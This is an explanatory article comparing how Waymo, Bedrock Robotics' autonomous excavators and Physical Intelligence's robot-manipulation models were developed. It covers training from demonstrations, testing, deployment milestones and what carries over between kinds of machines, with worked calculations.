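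A truck is an easy machine to transfer a learned driver to, since it shares the car's roads, traffic and laws. Yet in July 2025, *Ex-Waymo engineers launch Bedrock Robotics with $80M to automate construction* called Waymo's truck programme "now shuttered", without giving a reason. Sofman offered a possible reason when he told 8VC why he wouldn't start a company on public roads today. He said such a company has to handle everything that might happen on the roads before it can sell anything, and that this takes "a huge amount of capital". He wasn't talking about Waymo's trucks specifically, but the programme's closure suggests that reusing most of a model isn't enough to make a second machine a viable business.

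An excavator has far less in common with a car. Peterson says Bedrock had to build many datasets from scratch, and it started with an open-source foundation model that it retrained on its own recordings. Most of what the founders brought from Waymo was knowledge of how to develop such a system.

### Lessons from Waymo

Peterson remembers making separate models at Waymo for jobs such as tracking and classification, then linking them. Each link needed maintenance and made the system harder to change. To avoid this, Bedrock relies largely on a single end-to-end model, which he says a very small team can maintain because more of the work goes into choosing data and testing.

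Sofman thinks testing is the hardest part. He told 8VC that once a car's remaining problems turn up only once in a million miles, engineers can create half a dozen new problems for each one they fix, and work for a long time without making the car any safer. Collisions are too rare to show which changes helped, so engineers need other measures that go up and down with safety but respond much sooner.

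He also recalls that Waymo found about 99% of its bugs in simulation. Many of the simulated events were altered recordings of real drives. Very few were invented from scratch, because invented worlds leave out too much.

Another lesson was to start with a hard machine. Ajay Gummalla, a co-founder who also came from Waymo, says in Eclipse's *Breaking Ground with Bedrock* that most other things fall into place after that. Eclipse, a venture firm that helped set up Bedrock, reports that excavators typically make up about a quarter of a contractor's machines. Bedrock estimates that people need at least five years to master an excavator.

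Excavators are hard to automate, but the company's first big job was some of their easiest work, loading trucks from a pile over and over. Dan Green, a project manager at the contractor Sundt Construction, told Oitzman that his best operators find such work monotonous. An excavator that has learned to load trucks may still be a long way from digging safely around a buried gas pipe.

### How digging differs from driving

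An excavator's upper body turns on top of its tracks. The boom is the large arm attached to the body, the stick is the forearm, and the bucket hangs from the end of the stick. Peterson compares the machine to a robot arm that can move in five ways, mounted on tracks, so he expects methods from robot manipulation to apply.

The geometry is simple. If the boom, stick and bucket have lengths L₁, L₂ and L₃ and make angles θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ with the horizontal, the tip of the bucket is at

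distance = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos θ₂ + L₃ cos θ₃

height = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin θ₂ + L₃ sin θ₃

measured from the boom's pivot. To scrape a level surface, the operator has to shorten the distance while holding the height constant, which usually means moving all three parts at once. Small errors matter. If the boom is one degree off and carries the rest of the arm with it, a bucket tip 10 metres away will be about 17 centimetres out of place.

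Moving the joints to those angles is harder than calculating the angles. *ExACT* (2024), a paper on an end-to-end excavator system, explains that the hydraulics respond differently depending on the load, react after a delay, and have a dead zone in which a small command produces no movement. These effects are hard to capture in a physical model, which is a good reason to learn the control from recordings of skilled operators, who already compensate for them.

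Each scoop also reshapes the soil that the machine has to interpret before the next one, as Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) points out. This complicates simulation. When a simulated car drifts half a metre from its recorded path, the recording of the street is still mostly accurate. But when a simulated bucket takes a different scoop, the rest of the recorded pile is wrong, and the simulator has to calculate how the soil would have fallen. Sofman isn't sure how far to trust that physics. Altered recordings should still work for many safety tests, because a person walking towards the machine looks much the same whatever the shape of the pile.

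Testing is also trickier because there are many good ways to dig. A site manager gives the machine a plan, and two experts might carry it out with quite different scoops. A system that copied neither of them exactly could be just as good, so engineers have to measure results as well as resemblance. Bedrock counts cubic yards per shift. The hourly rate for a machine that never has to wait is

cubic yards per hour = bucket capacity × share filled × 3,600 / seconds per scoop

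A three-cubic-yard bucket that is 90% full and takes 20 seconds per scoop moves 486 cubic yards an hour. Slowing each scoop by two seconds cuts this to 442, a loss of 9%. Engineers could detect a change that large within a shift or two, which makes productivity much easier to improve than safety.

### Learning from operators

Bedrock mounts a rack with eight cameras, lidar, GPS and motion sensors on the cab roof and connects it to a computer in the cab, according to Equipment World's *Autonomous Construction Equipment Startup Bedrock Robotics Lands $80M in Funding*. Sofman says lidar is secondary to the cameras, though he expects it to help with safety and with surveying the ground. Bedrock advertises same-day installation with no permanent changes to the machine.

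The training data comes from sensors on machines at large construction projects. Sundt had several very experienced operators teach the system, and Green says in ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* that it consolidates their knowledge into one operator, even though each works differently. This can fail if training averages their styles into movements that none of them would make. Sofman compares the model to a language model that outputs a trajectory instead of words. Such a model can choose one way of working instead of blending several, but Bedrock hasn't published enough detail to confirm that its system does this.

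Bedrock says the machine learned from "tens of thousands of hours in the field". It isn't clear how many of those hours were people digging and how many were the software digging under supervision. Only the hours of software digging would include examples of the model's own mistakes.

The model handles perception, planning and movement. People still write the site plan, choose the training data and set the cost functions, so the system still relies on engineers' judgement. Bedrock also kept some safety checks when it moved to a single model, LeadDev reports. In 2025, the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, mentioned an added safety layer to stop the excavator hitting people or other machines. The system also monitors whether it is making progress and will "call home if it gets stuck", Peterson said.

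As with Waymo's validation layer, outsiders can't tell how independent these checks are.

### From the first machine to empty cabs

Bedrock went from its first simulation to its first working machine, an excavator named Fred, in four or five months. The table gives the main dates since then.

| Date | What happened | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First tests on a real site | Yes |
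| July 2025 | More than 15 systems in use | Yes |
| Autumn 2025 | 65,000 cubic yards moved at a 130-acre factory site | Yes |
| February 2026 | Engineers still validating collision avoidance | Yes |
| Mid-August 2026 | Paid digging in Nevada and Texas | Nobody in the cab, remote help available |
| October 2026 | Work under way at a further remote site in Texas | Nobody at the controls on at least some jobs |

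The factory site was in Phoenix, according to Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*. Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards there, so Bedrock's share was a little over 9%. People drove the dump trucks and stopped to be loaded as they would beside a human operator. One excavator digging without interruption at the 486 cubic yards an hour in the example above could move Bedrock's share in about 134 hours. The work takes longer in practice because excavators spend much of their time waiting for trucks, but the job was still a modest test for a system meant to work for years.

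In February 2026, Peterson told the Association for Advancing Automation that the technology was "ready to go", though each machine still needed a person to supervise it. Sofman has warned that a product designed for constant supervision seldom becomes one that can work alone, because its designers optimise for the average case instead of the worst. Bedrock's year of supervised work is consistent with that warning, because the company intended from the start to remove the operator and used the supervisors for testing, much as Waymo used its test drivers.

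Bedrock announced on 17 August that it had removed them. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reported two days later that the cabs were empty on several sites, and *Autonomous excavators are digging with empty cabs* (Knutsson, 2026) described the work as paid. Both reports draw on Bedrock's statements. They are good evidence that the deployments exist, since the company named its customers, but weaker evidence of how well the machines perform.

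The three sites were a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, an earthworks project in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a project with Zachry Construction. Peterson told Oitzman that the work was clearing earth, cutting and filling, and rough preparation for foundations (*Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, 2026). All the machines were new, and Bedrock had fitted them out and tested them at its headquarters, so the deployments hadn't yet tested the promise to convert a contractor's existing fleet in a day.

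The Zachry project involves 1.2 million cubic yards and the Champion project several million, but those figures are for the whole projects. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* notes that Bedrock hasn't disclosed how much its machines have moved on their own. The company says the machines are approaching human productivity, which implies they haven't reached it. It also says people rarely need to intervene remotely. A contractor would want to know how rarely, because remote supervision saves little labour unless one person can look after several machines.

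### Two years against six

Krishnan, an investor whose firm has a stake in Bedrock, wrote that "it took Waymo ~6 years and billions of dollars" to reach its first driverless milestone on public roads, whereas Bedrock needed two years. Bedrock had raised about $350 million by then. The six years presumably run from 2009 to the blind passenger's ride through Austin in 2015, and other milestones would give quite different results.

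| Milestone | Time since the project began | Where | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ride in Austin, 2015 | 6 years | A fixed route on public roads, a few times | No |
| Waymo's first regular driverless trips, 2017 | 8 years | Public roads in one suburb | No |
| Waymo's driverless service opens to everyone, 2020 | 11 years | Public roads around Phoenix | Yes |
| Bedrock's operator-free digging, 2026 | 2¼ years | Rough earthmoving on three building sites | Yes |

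If regular paid work is the standard, Krishnan understated how long Waymo took, which was about 11 years to offer driverless rides to everyone. But the dates don't show how hard each job was. Waymo had to deal with every child, cyclist and ambulance its cars met. Bedrock can choose its sites and tasks, and sell a machine that does only part of a human operator's job. Sofman told 8VC that he picked the industry partly for this reason.

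In 2025, Sofman mentioned geofencing, a virtual boundary, as a way to keep autonomous machines and people apart. By August 2026, however, Bedrock was saying that its excavators could work beside other equipment without barriers, according to Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites*. If a person or an unauthorised object gets too close, the machine stops until the area is clear. It then restarts without waiting for a human, so it needs to recognise correctly when the area is clear as well as when someone has entered it.

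Stopping is much easier on a building site than on a road, which Sofman calls a "pretty big advantage". A stopped robotaxi can block traffic, and Waymo (2023) added spoken alerts to let pedestrians know when a car was trying to get moving. When an excavator stops, the main consequence is usually a queue of dump trucks.

He also counts low speed as an advantage, which is true of the tracks but less so of the arm. Suppose an excavator turns eight times a minute with its bucket eight metres out. The bucket then travels at

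2π × 8 metres × 8 / 60 seconds ≈ 6.7 metres per second

or about 15 mph, with a heavy load of rock inside. The system has to detect a worker early enough to bring that to a halt. Dust can hide people, and so can the pile itself.

Nobody outside Bedrock can yet judge how reliably it does so, because the company hasn't published its operating hours, incidents or near misses. Even a perfect record so far would prove little. If human operators injured someone once every 100,000 hours (a made-up rate), Bedrock would need about 300,000 hours without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its machines were safer. Twenty excavators working 12 hours a day, seven days a week, would take almost three and a half years to log that many hours.

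The two-year figure also leaves out earlier work that Bedrock built on. Sofman says the company began with every lesson its founders could think of from Waymo, "which was on Alphabet's dime". Peterson had been working on self-driving since 2005 and had designed autonomous systems for the equipment maker Caterpillar. Bedrock could also buy cameras and lidar that Waymo once had to develop, and start from a foundation model that didn't exist in 2009. Its speed is therefore good evidence that an experienced team can now train a working machine without first programming one by hand, but it doesn't show how much of that speed came from the experience, the newer tools or the easier setting.

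Investors seem convinced. *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's value more than doubled between February and October.

### Caterpillar starts with the trucks

Caterpillar, which built some of the excavators that Bedrock has converted, first automated the trucks that haul rock in mines, then brought them to quarries. Caterpillar's *Tackle Your Toughest Worksite Challenges* says the first quarry to use them hauled nearly two million tonnes in a year with no reported injuries. The company plans to extend the technology to excavators and other construction machines, which can work independently or under remote control. It was about to begin tests on large worksites.

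Hauling rock along the same few roads is simpler than digging it up. John Krafcik, a former Waymo chief executive who has invested in Bedrock, said in a press release carried by Venture Capital Access Online that others move dump trucks "from point A to B" while Bedrock shapes the earth. But the hauling record is much larger. Bedrock's 65,000 cubic yards in Phoenix weighed perhaps 80,000 tonnes, about a twenty-fifth of what the quarry's trucks hauled in a year. Caterpillar can also learn from mines and quarries before it has to work on crowded building sites.

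Bedrock's customer Haydon plans to try the excavators next on trenches, which take more precision than moving earth in bulk because the machine has to follow a set path and depth. ENR reports that by the time of the Phoenix job, the engineering firm Bechtel had already used excavators from another rival, Built Robotics, to dig trenches for solar projects in Texas.

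## Household and factory manipulation: starting from a general model

Physical Intelligence has operators steer robot arms remotely and trains a general-purpose AI model on the recordings, because robot grippers don't already have expert operators to record, as excavators do. Goldberg used the company's recordings to measure his data gap. Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded the company in 2024, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). They had no engineered robot to replace, so their work tests whether a robot that handles objects can be developed without starting from one.

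### From a picture and a sentence to moving arms

The company's first model, π0 ("pi zero"), is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which means a VLM that engineers have adapted to move a robot. Sergey Levine, a co-founder who also teaches at Berkeley, explained the design to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He compared it to a language model with a little visual cortex and a little motor cortex attached. The language model is Gemma, which Google gives away. The robot works like this:

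1. Encoders turn the camera images into the same kind of numbers that the model uses for words, so it can process a view of a table together with the instruction "fold the shirt".

2. The model can break a long instruction into steps. Told to clean the kitchen, it might first write "pick up the plate".

3. A smaller network called the action expert produces a short sequence of movements for the arms and grippers.

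4. The arms carry out some or all of the sequence, and the model starts again with new images.

EMMA wrote its path as digits, one token at a time. That is too slow for arms that need new positions 50 times a second, so *π0* (2024) uses a method called flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a movement that a person demonstrated with random noise:

mixture = τ × (demonstrated movement) + (1 − τ) × (noise)

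Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the demonstrator moved a joint to 30 degrees and the noise is −10 degrees. With τ at 0.25, the mixture is 0 degrees. The network gets this mixture along with the images and the instruction, and learns that the change from the noise to the demonstration is 40 degrees. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and applies a fraction of the predicted change at a time. Ten steps of 4 degrees each take the joint value from −10 to 30. The real model does this for every joint and every moment in the sequence at once.

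Like the planner in Waymo's scaling study, this method doesn't blend different choices. If one operator picks up a shirt by the left sleeve and another by the right, the robot may pick it up by either one, depending on the starting noise.

According to Patel, the model took about a tenth of a second to respond and could draw on only the last second of what the robot had seen. That was enough for a robot to cope when Patel handed it inside-out shorts, but it wouldn't be enough to remember whether the soup already had salt. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes.

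### Tidying homes it had never entered

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot that could tidy a home without any training there. They used wheeled robots with two arms, and had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robots, laboratory tasks, and captioned pictures from the web. Some came from portable robot arms that the researchers could clamp to a surface, which let them record in more homes than they could reach with the wheeled robots. People also coached the robot by telling it which step to do next.

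The researchers then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The tasks were to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task in each home. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently, but the scores roughly measure the share of steps completed. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink would get about 50%, so a high average doesn't mean the robots usually finished the task.

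A second experiment tested how much variety matters. The researchers trained versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, giving each version the same number of distinct examples. Versions trained on more places generally performed better in mock homes, and the 104-place version did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

That result depended on the other data. When the researchers trained a model on the wheeled robots' recordings alone, it performed much worse, even when those recordings included the test homes. Removing the web data made no clear difference to how well the robot did the chores, but it made the robot worse at picking out kinds of objects it had never handled.

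So a robot can learn to do basic tidying in rooms it has never seen without an earlier hand-engineered system. In this case, most of the useful training data came from people operating a range of robots, none of which had to be good enough to sell.

### Learning from its own attempts

According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time. This is because small errors compound, as they did with ChauffeurNet.

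Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, dealt with this by letting the robot practise. Their method, called Recap, has four steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover.

2. A second network learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. It treats failure as a very large number of steps.

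3. The computer uses these predictions to judge each action, by working out whether the robot got closer to finishing than the time it spent would explain:

advantage = (steps left before) − (steps left after) − (steps taken)

4. The model trains again on everything, including the failures, with each action labelled "positive" or "negative" depending on whether its advantage passes a threshold. Operators' corrections always count as positive. From then on, the engineers ask the model only for positive actions.

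Suppose the prediction is that 3,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later it is 2,900. The prediction fell by 100 in 50 steps, so the advantage is 100 − 50, or +50. If the robot had instead picked up the coffee holder at an awkward angle and the prediction had risen to 3,400, the advantage would be −450. The model can then learn that the grip was the mistake, even though the failure might only become obvious when the holder won't fit into the espresso machine.

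The table shows how much practice each task took and the results. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it rises if the robot becomes faster or more reliable.

| Task | Time limit | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Over 90% success, throughput up 50% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | Under 90% success, throughput more than doubled |
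| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Over 90% success, throughput more than doubled |
| Build, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling, throughput doubled |

Practice roughly halved the failure rate on the shirt and espresso tasks. Most of the remaining failures in the box task happened because the robot ran out of time.

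In another test, the researchers tried to remove one fault. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. The paper's main text presents this as learning without human corrections, but its appendix lists more than 600 attempts with corrections for the same test.

The four robots shared only 300 practice attempts of up to 200 seconds each, which take less than 17 hours in total, or about four hours per robot. Waymo's learned driver practises over billions of simulated miles. A folding robot can practise on real shirts because a badly folded one does almost no harm.

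The trained robots also ran for long periods. One folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and another built 59 boxes for a factory that packs chocolates. In the best-known run, a robot made drinks at an espresso machine. Amin and colleagues say it worked for 13 hours straight, but the company's post gives its hours as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. Neither source explains the difference or reports how many drinks the robot made or how often it needed help.

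As in π0.5, a high-level part of the model turned an order such as "make me an espresso" into a series of shorter written instructions for the robot to follow. Training also depended on people, who judged the attempts, made the corrections and reset the scene after each try. Amin and colleagues list this dependence as the first thing to improve.

### One model for several jobs

Each π∗0.6 robot was a specialist retrained for one kind of task. In April 2026 the company replaced the specialists with a single model. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes training it on a much wider mixture of recordings, including failures, videos of people doing chores, and the specialists' own practice. A model trained on both good and bad examples would normally perform somewhere in between. To prevent this, the researchers labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether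 the robot had made a mistake. When the robot was running, they asked the model for fast, high-quality work.

The general model matched the specialists' success rates at laundry, espresso and boxes, and was sometimes faster. For Goldberg's plan, this means a company could put robots into narrow jobs and combine what they learn. But the test covered the same jobs the specialists had practised, so it shows that one model can hold several skills but gives little evidence about whether practising one job helps with another.

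Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes two better tests of that. In the first, the company asked a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task nobody had demonstrated. Given only that request, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained the high-level part of the model on those spoken instructions, and the robot could work through the task without a coach. When staff searched the training data, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related ones in a public dataset, so the appliance wasn't entirely new to the model.

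In the second test, the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never been used for laundry. It succeeded about as often as the company's expert operators did on their first try with those arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience, but the arms are hard to steer and the operators had no chance to practise. The comparison is fair because the task was new to both, but matching a person's first try with such arms is much less than doing the job well.

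### Paid work, with people on call

All the results so far come from Physical Intelligence's own tests. Physical Intelligence (2026) also published accounts by two companies that use its models to serve paying customers. These companies are its partners, so their accounts aren't independent either, but the companies do have to satisfy their customers.

Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses. One worked a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If this figure is the share of time the robot worked by itself, people controlled it for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In theory, one remote worker could then look after more than 20 robots, but the number would be lower in practice because several may need help at once.

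Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when a fold goes wrong. Weave compared two versions of the same model, only one of which included Weave's own data in its early training. That version missed 42% fewer grasps and needed 50% fewer interventions per load. This is evidence for the later part of the staged path, because it suggests that recordings from robots at work improved the model beyond what it had learned from general data. However, the deployed robots started with a learned model and had people on call to correct its mistakes, while Waymo had to make its first driver safe without anyone ready to take over.

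In October 2026, Physical Intelligence let outside developers retrain its latest models on their own data. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows some early results. Almond, which makes two-armed robots, trained one of the models to smooth the rough edges of parts for its own assembly after four days of work with them. Actor, which automates heavy machinery, used one to run a wheel loader with nobody inside, filling dump trucks on a commercial job in Utah. This is close to the work Bedrock's excavators do, and the model was developed from one for robot arms. The examples are mostly short videos without success rates. Some users also had trouble with their network connections, because most of the robots relied on models running in a data centre.

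According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, Physical Intelligence had no revenue at that point, although investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion. Ultra receives the money from packing orders. Dina notes that Skild AI, which also makes general software for robots, says its sales have passed $100 million a year, so at least one company seems to have found buyers.

### Why Levine expects robots to move faster than cars did

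Patel asked Levine why household robots wouldn't take as long as self-driving cars, which were still rare more than 15 years after Google began working on them. Levine's first answer was that 2025 was a better year to start than 2009. Back then, he said, engineers could produce a good demonstration with a partly hand-built perception system, then "hit a brick wall" when they tried it in new places. Learned perception now works much better in new places.

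Models have also gained some common sense, by which Levine means the ability to make reasonable guesses about things they haven't experienced. A vision-language model can predict what might happen to a robot that walks past a "slippery floor" sign, which no car could have done in 2009.

Both points are right, but they apply just as well to a driving company that starts today. They explain why a new robot company might beat Google's original timetable. Levine says they don't make robotics easier than driving, and he thinks handling objects is in some ways "a much, much harder problem".

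Levine's other arguments are specific to robots that handle things. He argues that these robots can usually correct their mistakes and learn from them. He points out that parents might let a child wash the dishes alone, even though dishes break, but wouldn't let one learn to drive alone. The π∗0.6 results support him, since the robots improved by failing hundreds of times. He acknowledges that some physical tasks are dangerous. Trying again won't fix a mistake such as leaving a gas hob on.

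People can also help a robot while it works, by taking over its arms or telling it what to do next, and their help produces training data. Ultra and Weave already work this way. Helping a car remotely is harder, because the helper may have only a second or two to prevent a crash.

There is also little software between the model and the motors. In π0.5, the model's outputs go straight to simple controllers, with no separate path planning or collision detection. A small team therefore has few parts to maintain or to rewrite for a new robot, but π0.5 has nothing like Waymo's validation layer to reject a dangerous movement. That may be acceptable for light arms folding laundry at a table, but much less so for a strong robot in a house with small children.

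Levine cares more about when robots can start learning from useful work than about when they will be finished. "The more narrowly you scope the thing," he told Patel, the earlier it can get into the real world. A packing station is an easy place to start because the table, lighting and task hardly change. But this also makes its data less varied than data from homes would be, and Black and colleagues found that variety helps even when the amount of data stays the same. Homes are a harder place to start because a robot needs to be fairly capable before anyone will want it there. Weave's compromise is to start in laundromats with a chore it also wants its robots to do in homes.

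Patel pressed Levine for a date by which robots could run a household on their own. Levine first said it would probably take less than ten years, then agreed that five was "a good median", which means 2030. By running a household, he meant following the owner's standing instructions about meals, laundry and shopping for six months or a year. He added that the estimate assumes some luck and that researchers still have questions to answer.

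His more modest forecast has held up. In 2025 he hoped that within a year or two a robot would be doing something people wanted done, and by February 2026 Ultra and Weave had robots doing paid work with his company's models.

The 2030 date requires far more reliability than the published results show. A household robot that does 30 chores a day and succeeds 90% of the time fails three times a day. At 99% it fails about twice a week, and at 99.9% about once a month. If each round of practice halved the failure rate, as it roughly did for making espresso, going from 90% to 99.9% would take about seven rounds per chore. It could take fewer if practice at one chore also improved others. As failures became rarer, robots would also need more attempts to find them. This doesn't rule out 2030, especially given how quickly AI has improved, but skill at new chores matters less than whether robots can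 keep improving at old ones with fewer people to judge and reset each attempt.

### Demonstrations without a steering wheel

Drivers already know a car's controls, but Physical Intelligence's operators have to learn to work through two-fingered grippers, and the recordings include their hesitations. Amin and colleagues note that correcting a robot by taking over while it moves disrupts the task, and that even experts can't use corrections to teach finer points such as speed. The operators found it hard to correct the T-shirt robot at all once it was nearly as fast as they were.

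Levine thinks the shortage of recordings is smaller than it sounds. The last time his company counted, its robot data was between ten and a hundred times smaller than the datasets people use to train models on images and text. That gap is far smaller than the one Goldberg calculated, mostly because the two men compare different things. Levine also said that nobody knows how much data robots need, and that the first priority is having enough to get them into useful work.

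Simulation is a weaker substitute for demonstrations in manipulation than in driving, because friction and contact are hard to simulate, as Goldberg described. Physical Intelligence avoided the problem by having π∗0.6 practise on real robots. This works when a few hundred attempts produce a clear improvement, but it would be a slow way to find a fault that appears once in 100,000 attempts.

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, makes a deeper objection in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that human skill with objects depends on touch. In his view, companies hoping to train humanoid robots on videos of people are leaving out the most important information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman with numbed fingertips took much longer to pick up and strike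 a match, although she could still see her hands.

Brooks also argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text partly because engineers had already found good ways to record and represent them. Nobody has done this for touch. If he is right, household robots need some engineering first, but on sensors and recordings rather than rules for behaviour. Brooks has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids, since he is co-founder and chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots.

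The best reply is that robots already handle objects without a sense of touch. The arms in the π∗0.6 tests had only cameras and readings of their joint and gripper positions, yet they fitted a coffee holder into an espresso machine and folded cardboard. Wrist cameras can show whether an object has slipped, and the position of a closed gripper shows whether it is holding anything. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence said that its latest model, after further training, had solved a series of very difficult everyday tasks from a challenge proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson. The challenge included washing a greasy pan and putting a key in a lock.

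These results are evidence that robots can do delicate work without a sense of touch. They don't refute Brooks, who is writing about humanoids with the dexterity of a person. A two-fingered gripper avoids much of the difficulty because it has so few ways to hold anything, but it can't do everything a hand can, such as turning a screw between finger and thumb while the other fingers hold the screwdriver.

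Other companies are trying to record human hands directly. Genesis AI, which raised $500 million in November 2026, is developing human-sized robot hands and a glove for collecting data, according to *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026). A person wearing such a glove could produce demonstrations while doing ordinary work, much as a driver does in a car with sensors. How well this answers Brooks depends on whether the glove records pressure and slipping as well as movement, and whether the robot's hands can feel them too.

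## What decides whether the path transfers

A company that wants to teach a robot by example needs a source of examples. The table compares the cases on this condition and four others. The last column shows whether an engineered system came first.

| Case | Source of demonstrations | Cost of an error | Simulation | Measuring success | Useful before full autonomy? | Engineered stage first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
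| Waymo | Staff and other road users | Can be a death | Good for traffic | Slow, as serious crashes are rare | Hardly | Yes |
| Tesla | Customers driving | Can be a death | Good for traffic | Slow | Yes, as driver assistance | Yes |
| Wayve | People driving | Can be a death | Good for traffic | Slow | Yes, with a supervising driver | No |
| Ambi's parcel sorters | Simulated grasps, then the robots' own picks | A dropped parcel | Good enough to start with | Fast and automatic | Yes | Partly |
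| Amazon's Robin arms | The robots' own picks | A dropped parcel | Little needed | Fast and automatic | Yes | Yes |
| Bedrock | Expert operators | Can be a death | Weak for soil, better for safety tests | Fast for output, slow for safety | Yes, for simple digging | No |
| Physical Intelligence | People steering robots remotely | Usually small | Weak for contact and friction | Fast, but people judge the attempts | Yes, with people on call | No |

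The starting date explains the last column better than the type of robot does, since Waymo and Wayve both work on cars but have different entries. Wayve, Bedrock and Physical Intelligence all started in 2017 or later, by which time a small company could train a network to control a machine. Google didn't have that option when it began its self-driving project in 2009.

Amazon had a better reason than most to begin with engineering. No one's job is to pick parcels with a suction arm, so it had no experts to record. Physical Intelligence solves the same problem by using remote operators, but it has to pay them for every hour of data.

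How serious errors are and how hard they are to measure affect how long the last stretch of development takes. Ambi could tell within hours whether a new model drops fewer parcels, but Waymo needs hundreds of millions of miles to show a lower death rate. Simulation helps with cars, but GM acknowledges in *Building the driver of the future* that even the most advanced simulators can't reproduce all the complexity of real driving. GM began supervised tests of its own automated system on public roads in March 2026.

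Somebody also has to pay for that last stretch, so it helps if the robot is useful early. Ambi found customers once its robots succeeded a little over 90% of the time. A robotaxi that still needs a driver earns no more than an ordinary taxi and costs more to build. Tesla avoided this problem by selling driver assistance, while Waymo relied on funding from Alphabet.

### What can carry over from Waymo

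Waymo has produced five things that might help with another robot: training methods, evaluation and safety practices, software tools, model weights (the values of a network's parameters after training) and driving data. How much of this another project can use depends on how similar its job is to Waymo's and on who owns each of the five.

Waymo can reuse nearly all of its driving software on a new vehicle. Its latest robotaxi, the Ojai, has a new and much cheaper set of sensors, but Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that the software is "pretty much the same" as in the previous cars. Waymo's trucks also started from its car models and learned mostly from car data.

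Even for cars, each new place requires some new work. Dolgov said in March 2026 that Waymo couldn't simply take its San Francisco driver to London. Driving on the left is easy for a computer, but Waymo still had to collect local data, adapt the driver to things such as unfamiliar signs, and test it. Cold winters also require new hardware to heat and clean the sensors, and more engineering to control the car on slippery roads.

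GM is reusing technology from another company, Cruise, whose robotaxis it stopped funding. It also kept the frameworks Cruise used to check that its cars were safe. GM says these add more than five million driverless miles of experience to its plan for a car whose driver can look away from the road, due in 2028. So GM is carrying over software and evaluation methods, and possibly model weights and data, but it hasn't yet sold a car that shows how much they helped.

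Bedrock seems to have taken only methods and practice from Waymo. Its first model weights and most of its data came from elsewhere. Sofman told Fast Company, in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that he wanted to apply "modern ML approaches we developed at Waymo" to construction, and he expected to deploy a product for a fraction of what Waymo had spent. People who leave Waymo can take their knowledge, but the tools, weights and recordings belong to Waymo, which sued Uber over trade secrets in 2017.

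None of the cases shows Waymo's weights or driving data improving a robot that isn't a road vehicle. Weights trained for one machine can be useful for a very different one, as when Actor ran a wheel loader with a model developed from a robot-arm model. But that model's general knowledge came originally from the internet, through a language model that Google gives away. A new company can start from the same language model without Waymo's help.

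That leaves knowledge of how to train and how to test. The testing knowledge is probably harder to get, because Waymo has published many of its training methods, and a company may not notice at first that it needs better tests. Sofman told 8VC that developers struggle first with getting the core system running, then with perception, then with behaviour. Evaluation becomes the hardest part only after that, when the company prepares to remove the human.

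### How much experience a fleet collects

In March 2026, Waymo said its cars were driving over four million autonomous miles a week, and Dolgov put the fleet at about 3,000 cars. If they average 20 mph, including stops, they collect

4,000,000 miles ÷ 20 miles per hour = 200,000 hours a week

A company with 100 teleoperated robots, each working 40 hours a week, collects

100 robots × 40 hours = 4,000 hours a week

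Waymo therefore collects about 50 times as much, although that figure depends on an assumed speed. The recordings in Waymo's 2025 scaling study averaged about 12.5 mph, which would give 320,000 hours a week, or 80 times as much. The mileage is easier to check, because Waymo (2026) reported over 220 million miles up to the end of March and a later update (Waymo, 2026) reported over 270 million up to the end of June. The increase is a little under four million miles a week, which is close to the stated rate given that both totals are rounded.

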